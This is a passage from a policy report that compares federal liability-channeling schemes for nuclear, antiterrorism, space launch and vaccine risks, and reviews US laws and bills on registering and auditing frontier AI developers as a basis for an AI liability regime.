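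A lower court dismissed the claim, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit revived it in *Cotter Corp., N.S.L. v. United States* (2025). The judges reasoned that the accident would not have happened without the material Mallinckrodt made for the government, and that the government could have foreseen harm after a sale. Cotter did not have to be helping with the contract when the harm occurred. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, stressing that Cotter had obtained the material for private benefit. The Court declined in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling*, 2026).

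The grid developer could argue that its model, like the residues, is dangerous, was made under a government contract, and later caused harm in private hands. But several facts that helped Cotter would be missing. The government owned the residues and sold them to avoid disposing of them. Mallinckrodt's 1962 agreement expressly covered accidents involving material, "design or other data" produced under the contract, and today's standard clause does not contain those words. The court also decided only that Cotter's claim could proceed, not that the government had to pay.

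The argument fails most clearly if the developer trained the underlying model with its own money and then adapted a copy for the agency. The public version would have existed without the contract, so the contract could not have caused the blackout even on the court's generous reading. The hospitals and factories could collect only from the developer's assets and insurance, which is the problem channeling is meant to solve.

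An agency could draft a wider clause covering every product built on the contract work. Taxpayers would then be insuring a commercial product without charging for it, and the department's answer to the subsidy complaint would no longer apply. The agency would also have little control over the risk. It could cancel the grid contract and bar the developer from federal work, but the developer could keep selling the public version. A competitor that had never worked for the government would have no cover, even if its model was just as dangerous.

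## Which nuclear businesses fall outside the full scheme, and what law governs them?

The industry pool takes in only power reactors with at least 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. Smaller reactors, universities and thousands of companies that handle radioactive material also need nuclear licenses, but some of them get much less cover than a large reactor does, and most get none. After an accident, the money would come from these sources:

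| License holder | Pays first | Pays next |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor of 100 megawatts or more | Site policy of $500 million | Industry pool |
| Smaller power reactor | Policy of $4.5 million to $74 million | Federal government, up to $560 million in all |
| Nonprofit educational institution with a reactor | The institution, up to $250,000 | Federal government |
| Most holders of materials licenses | The holder, from its own assets and any insurance it chose to buy | Nobody |

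For a smaller power reactor, the commission works out the required insurance from the reactor's capacity and the density of the local population. A plant with the minimum policy has slightly less than $560 million behind it, about $504.5 million, because the federal share stops at $500 million. Nonprofit educational institutions need no insurance for their licensed educational work, as the Third Circuit noted in *Estate of Ware v. Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania* (2017). (The Third Circuit is one of the regional federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind the trial courts in their own states.)

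### Two plants with six reactors each

NuScale Power's design places up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water, for a total of 462 megawatts. The 100-megawatt test applies to each reactor separately, so the plant would owe no retrospective premium. According to the Congressional Research Service, one policy of up to $74 million would cover all six reactors. If damages exceeded that, taxpayers would pay up to another $486 million, and victims would then depend on Congress for any further compensation.

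The owner of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would have to buy the full $500 million policy and join the pool, because each reactor is over the 100-megawatt threshold. Congress made joining cheaper for plants of this kind by counting reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts at one plant as a single reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. This plant's combined capacity would be 720 megawatts, so after an accident elsewhere its owner would owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million. The whole pool could still be used to cover an accident at the owner's own plant.

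The second plant would produce 56% more electricity than the first but have about 29 times as much money available to pay claims. The difference in funding comes from the size of each reactor, which the designer chooses. A company could build ten 99-megawatt reactors on one site and stay out of the pool, although engineering and construction costs probably affect that choice more than insurance does.

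In February 2025 the commission was studying higher insurance requirements for reactors under 100 megawatts. A modest increase would not help victims of a severe accident, because the federal indemnity shrinks as the required insurance grows. A $300 million requirement would leave the total at $560 million and move the cost from taxpayers to the owner. Only a requirement above $560 million would raise the total. The commission can change the insurance amounts by regulation, but the 100-megawatt threshold is in the statute, so the March 2026 amendment for Part 53 reactors could not change it.

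### Licenses that carry no cover

Most license holders have no reactor. They handle uranium, cesium or other radioactive material, and the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) cites a count of more than 18,000 of them. The government indemnifies these companies only if it first requires them to carry insurance, which it seldom does. According to the brief, the exceptions have historically been plutonium holders and a few other narrow groups.

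Cotter Corporation, which bought Mallinckrodt's uranium residues in the late 1960s, was one of the businesses outside the full scheme. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) explains that Cotter had a federal license to recover uranium from the material, but the license contained no indemnity agreement. It expired in 1974. When residents of the St. Louis area began to sue in 2012, Cotter had no pool to draw on and no federal promise of indemnity of its own.

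Ordinary insurance may not fill this gap, because insurers normally exclude nuclear damage on the assumption that Price-Anderson will pay. A materials licensee would have to pay claims from its own assets unless it has bought a special nuclear policy or its ordinary policy has a narrower exclusion.

### The federal lawsuit that Congress created in 1988

Before 1988, Price-Anderson brought claims into federal court only after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Three Mile Island did not qualify, so the resulting suits were spread across state and federal courts and could not be consolidated. Congress responded by creating the "public liability action," a federal claim for harm from any "nuclear incident."

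The definition of a nuclear incident covers any occurrence in the United States that causes injury, illness, death or property damage through the hazardous properties of nuclear material. It does not mention a license or an indemnity agreement. State law still determines who is liable, except where it is inconsistent with section 170.

Victims cannot avoid the federal action by leaving it out of their complaint. In *Matthews v. Centrus Energy Corporation* (2021), people living near a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio sued under state law alone and expressly disclaimed Price-Anderson. The defendants moved the case to federal court and had it dismissed. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the residents had described a nuclear incident, whatever they called it, and that a nuclear incident can be a slow leak over decades.

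### Does the action reach a company with no indemnity agreement?

A federal trial court in New Jersey decided in *Gilberg v. Stepan Co.* (1998) that a nuclear incident can happen only at a site that an indemnity agreement covers. The judge thought the definition of a nuclear incident needed a limit and took one from the neighboring definition of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A Missouri trial court later agreed. According to the Federalist Society's *In re Cotter Corporation*, that court read the statute as requiring an occurrence away from the location specified "in the applicable indemnity agreement." Without an agreement there is no such location, so there can be no incident.

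This reading would confine the federal action to companies inside the financial scheme, but it would also restore a limit Congress had just removed. The Fifth Circuit made this objection in *Acuna v. Brown & Root* (2000), a case brought by uranium mine workers, their families and people living nearby. The court pointed out that one purpose of the 1988 amendments was to extend federal jurisdiction beyond extraordinary nuclear occurrences, and it found *Gilberg* contrary to Congress's intent. It also considered it irrelevant that a state, rather than the federal commission, regulated the industry.

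The question arose in *Estate of Ware*, a case about university research. Jeffrey Ware, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, exposed mice and rats to cesium-137 to study how radiation affects astronauts. He developed a rare brain cancer in 2010 and died a year later. His widow, Barbara Boyer, sued the university in state court, alleging that it had failed to monitor and protect him. The university had no reactor and no indemnity agreement, but it moved the radiation claims to federal court under Price-Anderson. The trial judge remarked that "nuclear incident" seemed a peculiar description of a researcher's injury on campus.

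The Third Circuit nonetheless held that the Act applied. Cesium-137 is a nuclear material under the statute, and Boyer alleged that its radiation had killed her husband, so her claim met the statutory definition. The judges adopted *Acuna*'s criticism of *Gilberg* and did not require an indemnity agreement. They did not decide whether the Act covers unlicensed defendants, because the university had a license. Pennsylvania had issued it under authority delegated by the commission, and the court treated it as equivalent to a federal license.

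In 2022 the Eighth Circuit went further in *In re Cotter Corporation*, also known as *Banks v. Cotter*. Property owners had sued Cotter and others over contamination of Coldwater Creek, near St. Louis. A federal trial court in Missouri sent their claims back to state court because Cotter had no indemnity agreement. The Eighth Circuit reversed. Because the statute does not define "occurrence," the court used the word's ordinary meaning, "something that takes place," and held that the federal action covers every nuclear incident, with or without a license or an indemnity agreement.

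The property owners asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Mealey's *Certiorari Sought In Jurisdictional Dispute Over Radioactive Waste Claims* (2022) summarizes their argument that the Act cannot govern a company that took no part in its insurance and indemnity scheme and did no work connected with a federal contract. The Court denied the petition, according to Certpool. A denial does not endorse the ruling below, but three appeals courts now agree that the Act can apply without an indemnity agreement, and the contrary decisions come from trial courts.

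The need for a license is less settled. A Tennessee trial court held in 2011 that the Act applies only to license holders. In Florida, companies tried to invoke the Act because uranium was among the many hazardous substances in the sludge ponds at a chemical waste site, and a judge dismissed a literal reading of the statute as "Hogwash!" Some limits apply regardless of licensing. The University of Pennsylvania's lawyer conceded that the Act would not cover harm from X-rays and CAT scans, because that harm does not come from the kinds of nuclear material the statute lists.

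### Which standard of care applies?

The companies in these cases wanted to be under Price-Anderson even though it gave them no money. One reason is that many federal courts judge a defendant's conduct only by federal radiation limits. In those courts, a company that stayed within the limits owes nothing, even if a state jury would have found it careless.

Boyer's case shows how much this can matter. Federal rules let a licensee expose a worker to 5 rem of radiation a year. Ware had received 0.075 rem over 16 years, which averages about a thousandth of the limit. Boyer accepted that she could not win a Price-Anderson claim on those figures and tried to withdraw it, but the trial judge refused. The Third Circuit observed that neither side had cited any legal source for treating the limit as decisive, but it did not pursue the question because Boyer had conceded the point. She might well have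 lost under state law too, because she had produced no expert evidence.

The Eighth Circuit rejected the federal standard of care in *Nikki Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation* (2024). Two sisters blamed their cancer on radioactive waste that Cotter and others had handled near Coldwater Creek. The defendants argued that only the federal government may regulate radiation hazards, and that letting a jury apply Missouri's standard of care would amount to state regulation of those hazards. American Nuclear Insurers filed a brief supporting the defendants.

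The Eighth Circuit answered Cotter's argument with *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). In that case, the Supreme Court held that federal law did not block a jury's award of punitive damages under state law after plutonium escaped from a nuclear facility and injured someone. The Court acknowledged the tension between exclusive federal safety regulation and state damages, but concluded that Congress had knowingly accepted both. *Silkwood* concerned a remedy and Cotter's argument concerned the standard of care, but the Eighth Circuit thought the Supreme Court's reasoning was broad enough to cover both.

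The court's textual argument is stronger. The 1988 amendments displace state law only where it conflicts with section 170, and that section does not mention radiation limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had said in 1986 that compliance with its rules is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it. The Eighth Circuit also quoted Neil Gorsuch, who as an appeals judge had compared nuclear power with cars and medical devices, for which federal agencies set safety rules in advance and state juries still award damages afterward.

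The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal on May 18, 2026 (Nuclear News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination*, 2026), even though the federal government had told the justices that the lower court's decision was wrong. A company's tort liability therefore depends on where it operates. The National Law Review lists the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits as places where a licensee that follows the federal rules is protected from tort liability, but a company in Missouri could follow the same rules and still lose a suit.

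### Cover through another company's contract

In 2025, the Federal Circuit revived Cotter's separate suit for indemnity under Mallinckrodt's old government contract. A company with no indemnity agreement of its own may therefore still be covered if the material that caused the harm came from someone who had one.

The Department of Justice objected that the court's reading defeats the discretion Congress gave the government over materials licenses. The government had licensed Cotter and chosen not to indemnify it, but taxpayers could have to pay anyway. The department also warned that courts might extend the decision to the indemnity for licensees, because it also covers liability "arising out of or in connection with" the licensed activity. A company that bought material from an indemnified licensee could then try Cotter's argument.

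Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. The department wanted the Supreme Court to take the case, so it emphasized the thousands of licensees without indemnity. Cotter wanted the Court to decline it and called its own situation rare, although in the *Mazzocchio* case it had cited 18,000 license holders to show the same Court how important Price-Anderson liability was. In March 2026 Cotter made its argument again in another suit against the government, for about $9 million, over what it called a "virtually identical" claim.

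### What an AI statute would have to specify

In the nuclear cases, a company can face a federal cause of action without a fund to pay claims. Harm from nuclear material triggers the federal action, which determines where victims sue and under what rules. Funded cover, which determines whether anyone can pay them, usually requires a large reactor, an indemnity agreement or a government contract. If the company has no such cover, victims also go without the waivers of defenses that accompany it.

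Suppose Congress created a federal action for any catastrophic harm from an AI model, along with an insurance pool for licensed frontier developers. An unlicensed company with $20 million modifies a published model and sells it to hospitals. The model recommends wrong doses, and patients suffer $300 million in losses. The patients would have to sue under the federal action, but the pool would owe them nothing. If the statute also made compliance with federal testing rules a complete defense, the company might escape liability without having paid for insurance.

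Congress could avoid this by making the license trigger both the action and the pool. The hospital company would then stay under state tort law, and its compliance with federal rules would not automatically protect it. But one accident could then produce parallel cases. The Missouri trial court's ruling would have sent the property owners' claims against Cotter to state court while a related claim against Mallinckrodt stayed in federal court. With AI, patients might have to sue the model's developer in one court and the company that modified it in another, with each defendant blaming the other.

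A broad federal action could instead come with a narrower defense, available only to companies that had bought the required insurance. That would keep all the claims together and deny uninsured companies the scheme's protection, but the patients would still recover only $20 million.

To get them more, Congress would have to extend the pool to anyone liable for harm from a licensed developer's model, much as the nuclear indemnity extends to "any other person." It would then need to say how far that coverage extends once others have copied, altered and resold the model. The 1957 Act left the equivalent question open for nuclear material, and Cotter and the government are still litigating it.

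## Have other federal schemes limited or channeled liability without a license?

Price-Anderson ties its coverage to a license or a contract, but Congress has also limited or channeled liability through other legal means. Three schemes are close enough to compare: the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects sellers of antiterrorism technology; 1988 amendments that cover commercial rocket launches; and a 1986 law that protects makers of childhood vaccines.

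| | SAFETY Act | Space launch | Childhood vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a firm in | A government designation, which the seller applies for | A launch license | Making a vaccine on a federal list |
| Whom victims can sue | Only the seller, according to the regulations | Anyone at fault | The government first, then the maker on narrow grounds |
| Required insurance | Set for each seller | Set for each operation, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders | None |
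| Who pays above it | Nobody | The government if Congress agrees, then the launch company | A fund raised by a tax on each dose pays from the first dollar |
| Use so far | Many designations, but no known court ruling on the cap | No known federal payment | Roughly 12,000 awards |

### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a company that sold bomb detectors faced much the same risk as a reactor supplier in 1957, because one failure could bring claims far larger than the company was worth. Congress responded in November 2002 with the SAFETY Act. The Department of Homeland Security (2006) called the Act's liability protections "critical incentives" for developing and deploying such technology.

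A seller that wants protection applies to the department. Under *Administration*, a section of the U.S. Code, the secretary "may" designate a technology after considering, among other things, whether it has proved useful and whether it exposes the seller to extraordinarily large or unquantifiable claims. A service or software can qualify if it was designed, modified or bought specifically to fight terrorism or limit the harm. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, lists airports, sports stadiums and bus terminals among the holders of this protection and reports growing interest from cybersecurity firms.

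The Act doesn't require anyone to apply for a designation. A company can sell the same scanner without one and remain under ordinary tort law. FindLaw's *The SAFETY Act of 2002*, an early commentary, reports that many manufacturers did so, apparently because they could find enough insurance anyway.

A designated seller must carry the liability insurance that the department certifies for it. The department cannot require more coverage than private insurers will sell on terms that keep the product's price reasonable. The policy must also protect the seller's suppliers and customers, and all these companies must agree to bear their own losses instead of suing one another. In return, *Litigation management* and the next section of the U.S. Code cap the seller's total liability for an attack at the amount of insurance it must carry.

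Suppose the department requires $100 million of insurance for a stadium's screening system, a bomber gets through, and the victims lose $2 billion. The seller and its insurer would owe at most $100 million. The Act provides no federal money for the other $1.9 billion. Victims could still sue the terrorists, who are unlikely to have that much money. The Act also bars punitive damages, limits pain-and-suffering damages to people with physical injuries, and reduces each award by whatever the victim receives from other sources, such as life insurance.

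The department therefore uses one number to set both the insurance requirement and the liability cap. A low number reduces the seller's premium and its maximum loss, and leaves victims to bear any losses above the cap. Price-Anderson also leaves losses above its cap uncovered, but its cap for a large reactor includes an industry pool of about $15 billion.

A seller can seek further protection by asking the department to review the technology's design. If the department finds that the technology works as intended and is safe for its intended use, it issues a certificate. Courts must then presume that the seller has the "government contractor defense," which can defeat a claim entirely. A victim can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when submitting information to the department.

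It is less clear whether the Act channels liability in the strict sense. *Litigation management* in the Code of Federal Regulations lets victims sue only the seller, and expressly protects buyers, suppliers and downstream users. This is legal channeling, which goes further than Price-Anderson. The statute itself doesn't list these protected parties. It requires the seller's insurance to protect customers and suppliers "to the extent of their potential liability," which would be odd if they could never be liable. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they may give the regulation less weight than before.

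The best opportunity to resolve this question came after a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed dozens of people at a concert in October 2017. The company that provided security at the concert had SAFETY Act protection for its services, and in 2018 MGM asked federal courts to declare that the Act barred the victims' claims against MGM itself. One difficulty was that the Act's definition of an "act of terrorism" calls for a finding by the Homeland Security secretary, who had not made one for the shooting. MGM agreed in 2019 to settle for up to $800 million, before any court ruled on the question.

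### Commercial space launch

Private companies need a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket from the United States, and US citizens need one to launch abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), Congress created the license in 1984 and added liability rules in 1988. Licensing also came before liability rules in nuclear law.

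The license has purposes besides insurance. The FAA reviews each operation for its effects on public safety, national security, foreign policy and the environment. The government also has its own interest in licensing launches, because a 1972 treaty makes a country liable for damage on the ground in other countries from objects launched from its territory, even if a private company launched them and nobody was careless. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch and reentry licensing now falls under a single rule, Part 450.

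Each licensee must buy insurance, or otherwise prove that it can pay, for the "maximum probable loss" that the FAA calculates. The ceiling is $500 million for claims by outsiders and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if the world market cannot supply that much at reasonable cost. The policy must also protect the launch company's contractors and customers and the government. This is economic channeling, because outsiders can still sue any of them in federal court. The participants also sign cross-waivers under which each bears its own losses, so a satellite owner cannot recover from the rocket company if the satellite burns up on the launch pad.

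An industry committee reported in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024) that the insurance required for outsiders' claims is often about $100 million. The FAA estimates how many outsiders a failure could kill or injure, leaving out outcomes less likely than one in ten million, and counts $3 million for each. About 33 casualties would therefore require $100 million. The FAA has used the $3 million figure since 1986. If it used $7.5 million, the value of a life that the Federal Emergency Management Agency adopted in 2020, the same 33 casualties would require almost $250 million.

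The one-in-ten-million threshold is partly a policy choice. In 1996 the FAA said that a threshold of one in a million would have made the maximum probable loss zero, and it did not think Congress intended to require no insurance. The committee wanted the FAA to adopt one in a million and keep the $3 million figure. Its members had an obvious interest in lower requirements, but they also pointed out that modern calculations at one in a million would no longer give a loss near zero.

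For claims above the insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The Government Accountability Office's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) put this at about $2.7 billion in 2012 dollars, which is close to $4 billion today after adjusting for consumer prices. The government has not promised to pay these claims, although SpaceNews wrote in December 2024 that it "would pay" them. Under *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, a section of the U.S. Code, payment depends on Congress having appropriated the money or approving a compensation plan from the President after the accident. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* (2018), a post on the blog Ground Based Space Matters, gives the example of a foreign company that launches from the United States under an FAA license and causes more than $1 billion of damage,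 which Congress could decline to cover.

Suppose a launch caused the same $2 billion loss as in the stadium example, and the launch company had $100 million of insurance. The President would have to send Congress a plan within 90 days of a court finding that the claims might exceed the insurance. The plan could ask for at most $1.5 billion, because Congress adjusted the overall ceiling for inflation but not the limit on a plan. If Congress approved the full amount, $400 million of claims would remain. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, 2025) describes the launch company as liable for everything above the federal layer, so the company would owe that money, and the scheme has no liability cap. If Congress refused to pay, the company would owe $1.9 billion, and the victims' compensation would depend on whether it had the money. The government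 will not pay for damage that results from the licensee's willful misconduct.

The federal layer is also temporary, covering only licenses for which the FAA receives a complete application by September 30, 2028. Congress has extended the deadline nine times since 1999. It let the deadline pass at the end of 2012 and 2013 and renewed the provision about two weeks later each time, according to the U.S. Code's record of the amendments. The insurance requirement has no expiration date. Companies with an experimental permit instead of a license must also buy insurance, but they get no federal layer.

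As far as the record shows, no federal payment has ever been needed. The House Science Committee (2012) said this was true at the time. The industry committee wrote in 2024 that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 had injured no uninvolved people, and that claims after failed launches had been a small fraction of the required insurance.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the FAA's models are right and the $500 million ceiling does not limit the required insurance, the chance that a launch causes more damage than its insurance covers is below one in ten million, so we would expect a thousand launches without a federal payment. Traffic is also growing. Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Space Dominance* that there were 217 US commercial launches in 2025 and that the government expects more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. A single year would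 then involve about as much exposure as the whole record up to 2024.

NASA has a separate power that resembles the Department of Energy's. Under *Indemnification; NASA Launch Services and Reentry Services*, a section of the U.S. Code, it can agree by contract to cover a launch provider's liability above the provider's insurance. The contract triggers this coverage, but NASA still requires insurance for the maximum probable loss.

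### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, families filed many lawsuits over the whooping cough component of a combined childhood vaccine. Two of its three American makers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Although that estimate was the company's own, the two departures make the vaccine case stronger evidence of a liability problem than the nuclear hearings of 1956 and 1957, where companies could only say what they would do.

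The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 ties liability protection to a product. The act covers a vaccine after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress taxes it, and the health secretary adds it to an official list called the Vaccine Injury Table. The maker does not have to apply and cannot opt out while it sells the vaccine.

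A person claiming a vaccine injury must first file a claim with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The defendant is the health secretary, not the vaccine's maker, and the claimant need not prove fault. If the Vaccine Injury Table lists the injury and it appeared within the stated time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the claimant must prove that the vaccine caused it. An award can include medical costs and lost earnings, but Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 and set the payment for a death at the same amount, with no adjustment for inflation.

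A claimant who rejects the outcome can still sue the maker, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. That leaves mainly suits over contaminated or badly made doses and over inadequate warnings.

The Act does not require vaccine makers to buy liability insurance. An excise tax pays for the awards. The rate is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. Makers of competing vaccines pay the same rate even if one product is safer, so the tax gives them no reason to improve safety. Unlike the nuclear pool, the compensation fund collects money before anyone is hurt.

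This is the only one of the three schemes with a long record of paying victims. By 2025 it had paid more than $5 billion on roughly 12,000 claims. But those claims were for separate injuries spread over more than three decades, so a steady tax could finance them. A single accident costing tens of billions of dollars would exhaust the fund.

The 1986 Act presupposes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses vaccines, although the license is not a step in the compensation process. A company ordinarily cannot sell a vaccine in the United States until the FDA has reviewed the evidence of its safety and effectiveness and licensed it. The agency can also inspect the factory. Federal licensing of vaccines dates from 1902. If a maker has followed the FDA's rules, the Act requires courts to presume that its warnings were adequate and, in most cases, bars them from awarding punitive damages.

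The *Bruesewitz* justices disagreed about how much protection this regulation provides. The majority thought Congress had left improving vaccine designs to federal agencies and the compensation program instead of juries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that nobody would then make sure manufacturers kept their designs up to date, because the FDA does not require them to replace a licensed vaccine with a better one. Her objection also applies to Chief Justice Burger's reliance on licensing to defend the nuclear cap, if a regulator checks a product once and then requires little more of its designer.

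### Which legal acts have been enough?

Congress can legally limit and channel liability without requiring a license. For designated technologies, the SAFETY Act specifies the defendant, requires insurance and caps liability. The vaccine program covers vaccines that are listed and taxed. The Department of Energy and NASA use contracts. Shipping law relies on a certificate that a vessel's owner can pay for an oil spill.

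The SAFETY Act is weaker support for a simple registry. Applying is voluntary, but officials then examine the technology, decide whether it deserves protection and set the required insurance. With a registry, nobody would make those judgments. State programs that would reward AI developers for voluntary verification resemble SAFETY Act designation because someone has to do the verifying.

Designation also gives the government less control afterward than a license does. If the department withdraws a designation, the seller loses its protection for future sales but can stay in business. The FAA can ground a rocket by suspending its launch license, and can seek fines of up to $100,000 for each day of a violation. In 2024 it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX over two launches. The power to ground rockets matters far more than a fine of that size to a company as large as SpaceX.

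Like Price-Anderson, the launch and vaccine schemes relied on licensing that Congress had created for other reasons, mainly safety. The SAFETY Act is closer to the frontier AI case, because no general license existed for antiterrorism products and Congress had to give the Department of Homeland Security the new job of reviewing them.

Neither the SAFETY Act nor the launch scheme has an industry pool, however. The vaccine tax is closer to the nuclear pool because every maker of a listed vaccine must pay it. A tax could therefore finance a common fund without a license, provided the government could identify the taxpayers and count what they sell. For vaccines, FDA licensing already identifies the makers.

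## Which US laws and bills already register or license frontier developers?

No US law requires a license to develop or release a frontier AI model. New York will require the largest developers to register from January 1, 2027, California already requires them to publish safety documents, and Illinois will require outside audits. Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Senators and AI companies have also made proposals.

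In early December 2026 the measures divide as follows:

| What the measure does | Enacted | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Defines a class of firms and makes them disclose | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's blueprint |
| Makes firms register | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
| Requires outside audits | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's blueprint |
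| Lets the government block a model | Export controls, for transfers abroad | FRONTIER Act, Senate draft, Anthropic's draft, Amodei's plan |
| Requires developers to hold a license | None | Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework |
| Makes developers buy insurance | None | None known |
| Limits who can be sued, or for how much | None | Illinois SB 3444 (developers), FRONTIER Act (auditors only) |

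### Disclosure in California, registration in New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. California does not keep a register of developers, and the law contains no insurance requirement, liability cap or liability channeling.

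New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

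The main addition is a registry. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the law on registration, a large developer must file a statement that gives:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more now or in the past five years, and for a public company only a holder of 50% or more;
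- three contact people, the first of whom answers the state's inquiries.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed and divide the cost of administering the law among them.

The registration section creates a registry rather than a licensing system. It provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current statement, but a developer meets that requirement by filing the form and paying its share. The section does not make registration depend on the model's safety, and it gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty under the law. That is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1%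 of the revenue of the smallest company the section could apply to.

The registry opened on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The office that runs the registry is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurance companies in New York. The department could therefore judge whether a developer's insurance was adequate, but the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to have any. The office can add questions to the statement and might ask developers whether they are insured.

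Developers must also report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny points out that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption would be a drawback for a liability scheme, because insurers already have few AI accidents to learn from.

### A national registry

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal registry, using much of New York's wording. Developers would file a statement with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and renew it every year. Those operating without a statement would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

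The bill would also strengthen enforcement by letting the US attorney general ask a court for an injunction to ensure compliance with any provision of the section that contains the registration rule. A judge could therefore order an unregistered developer to stop operating its model until it filed the registration form. But the developer could end the dispute by submitting it, since the bill gives the under secretary no power to reject a truthful form.

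The federal bill defines a large developer differently from the states, as a company that, over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company that spent $2 billion over three years and earned $200 million would not count as large in California or New York, but would have to register under the federal bill.

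Federal registration under the FRONTIER Act would probably end New York's registration requirement. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The auditing category includes requirements to obtain "registration" in connection with developing or releasing a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The sponsors say in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that they want a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules.

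The clause has no delayed effective date, but registration would not begin until a year after the bill became law. For most of that year, states could not enforce their registries and there would be no federal registry.

Ordinary tort law would survive because the bill preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. It is less clear whether a state could still require frontier developers to carry insurance. Insurance is not one of the three areas, but the clause covers certifications that a state requires before a release if they relate to reducing catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that these include a certificate of financial responsibility, while the state could reply that such a certificate concerns paying for harm rather than preventing it.

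The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the legislation database LegiScan.

### Audits, and a license for the auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in a state law. An audit lets outsiders see a developer's safety practices, but Illinois doesn't require anyone to insure the developer based on the audit.

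Obernolte and Trahan took up the idea in a June 2026 discussion draft. IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that the draft builds on and expands the Illinois audit rule, with audits every six months. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the auditors would be "independent verification organizations" that need a federal license. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would grant and oversee the licenses, which developers would not need.

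The July bill kept this arrangement but moved the licensing power to the new under secretary. Large developers would have to hire an ordinary outside auditor once a year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed organization, which would report at least every six months on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

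The bill protects only licensed auditors from liability. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue them for property damage. People who were seriously injured, or representatives of those killed or injured, could sue only for willful misconduct and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the bill's rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

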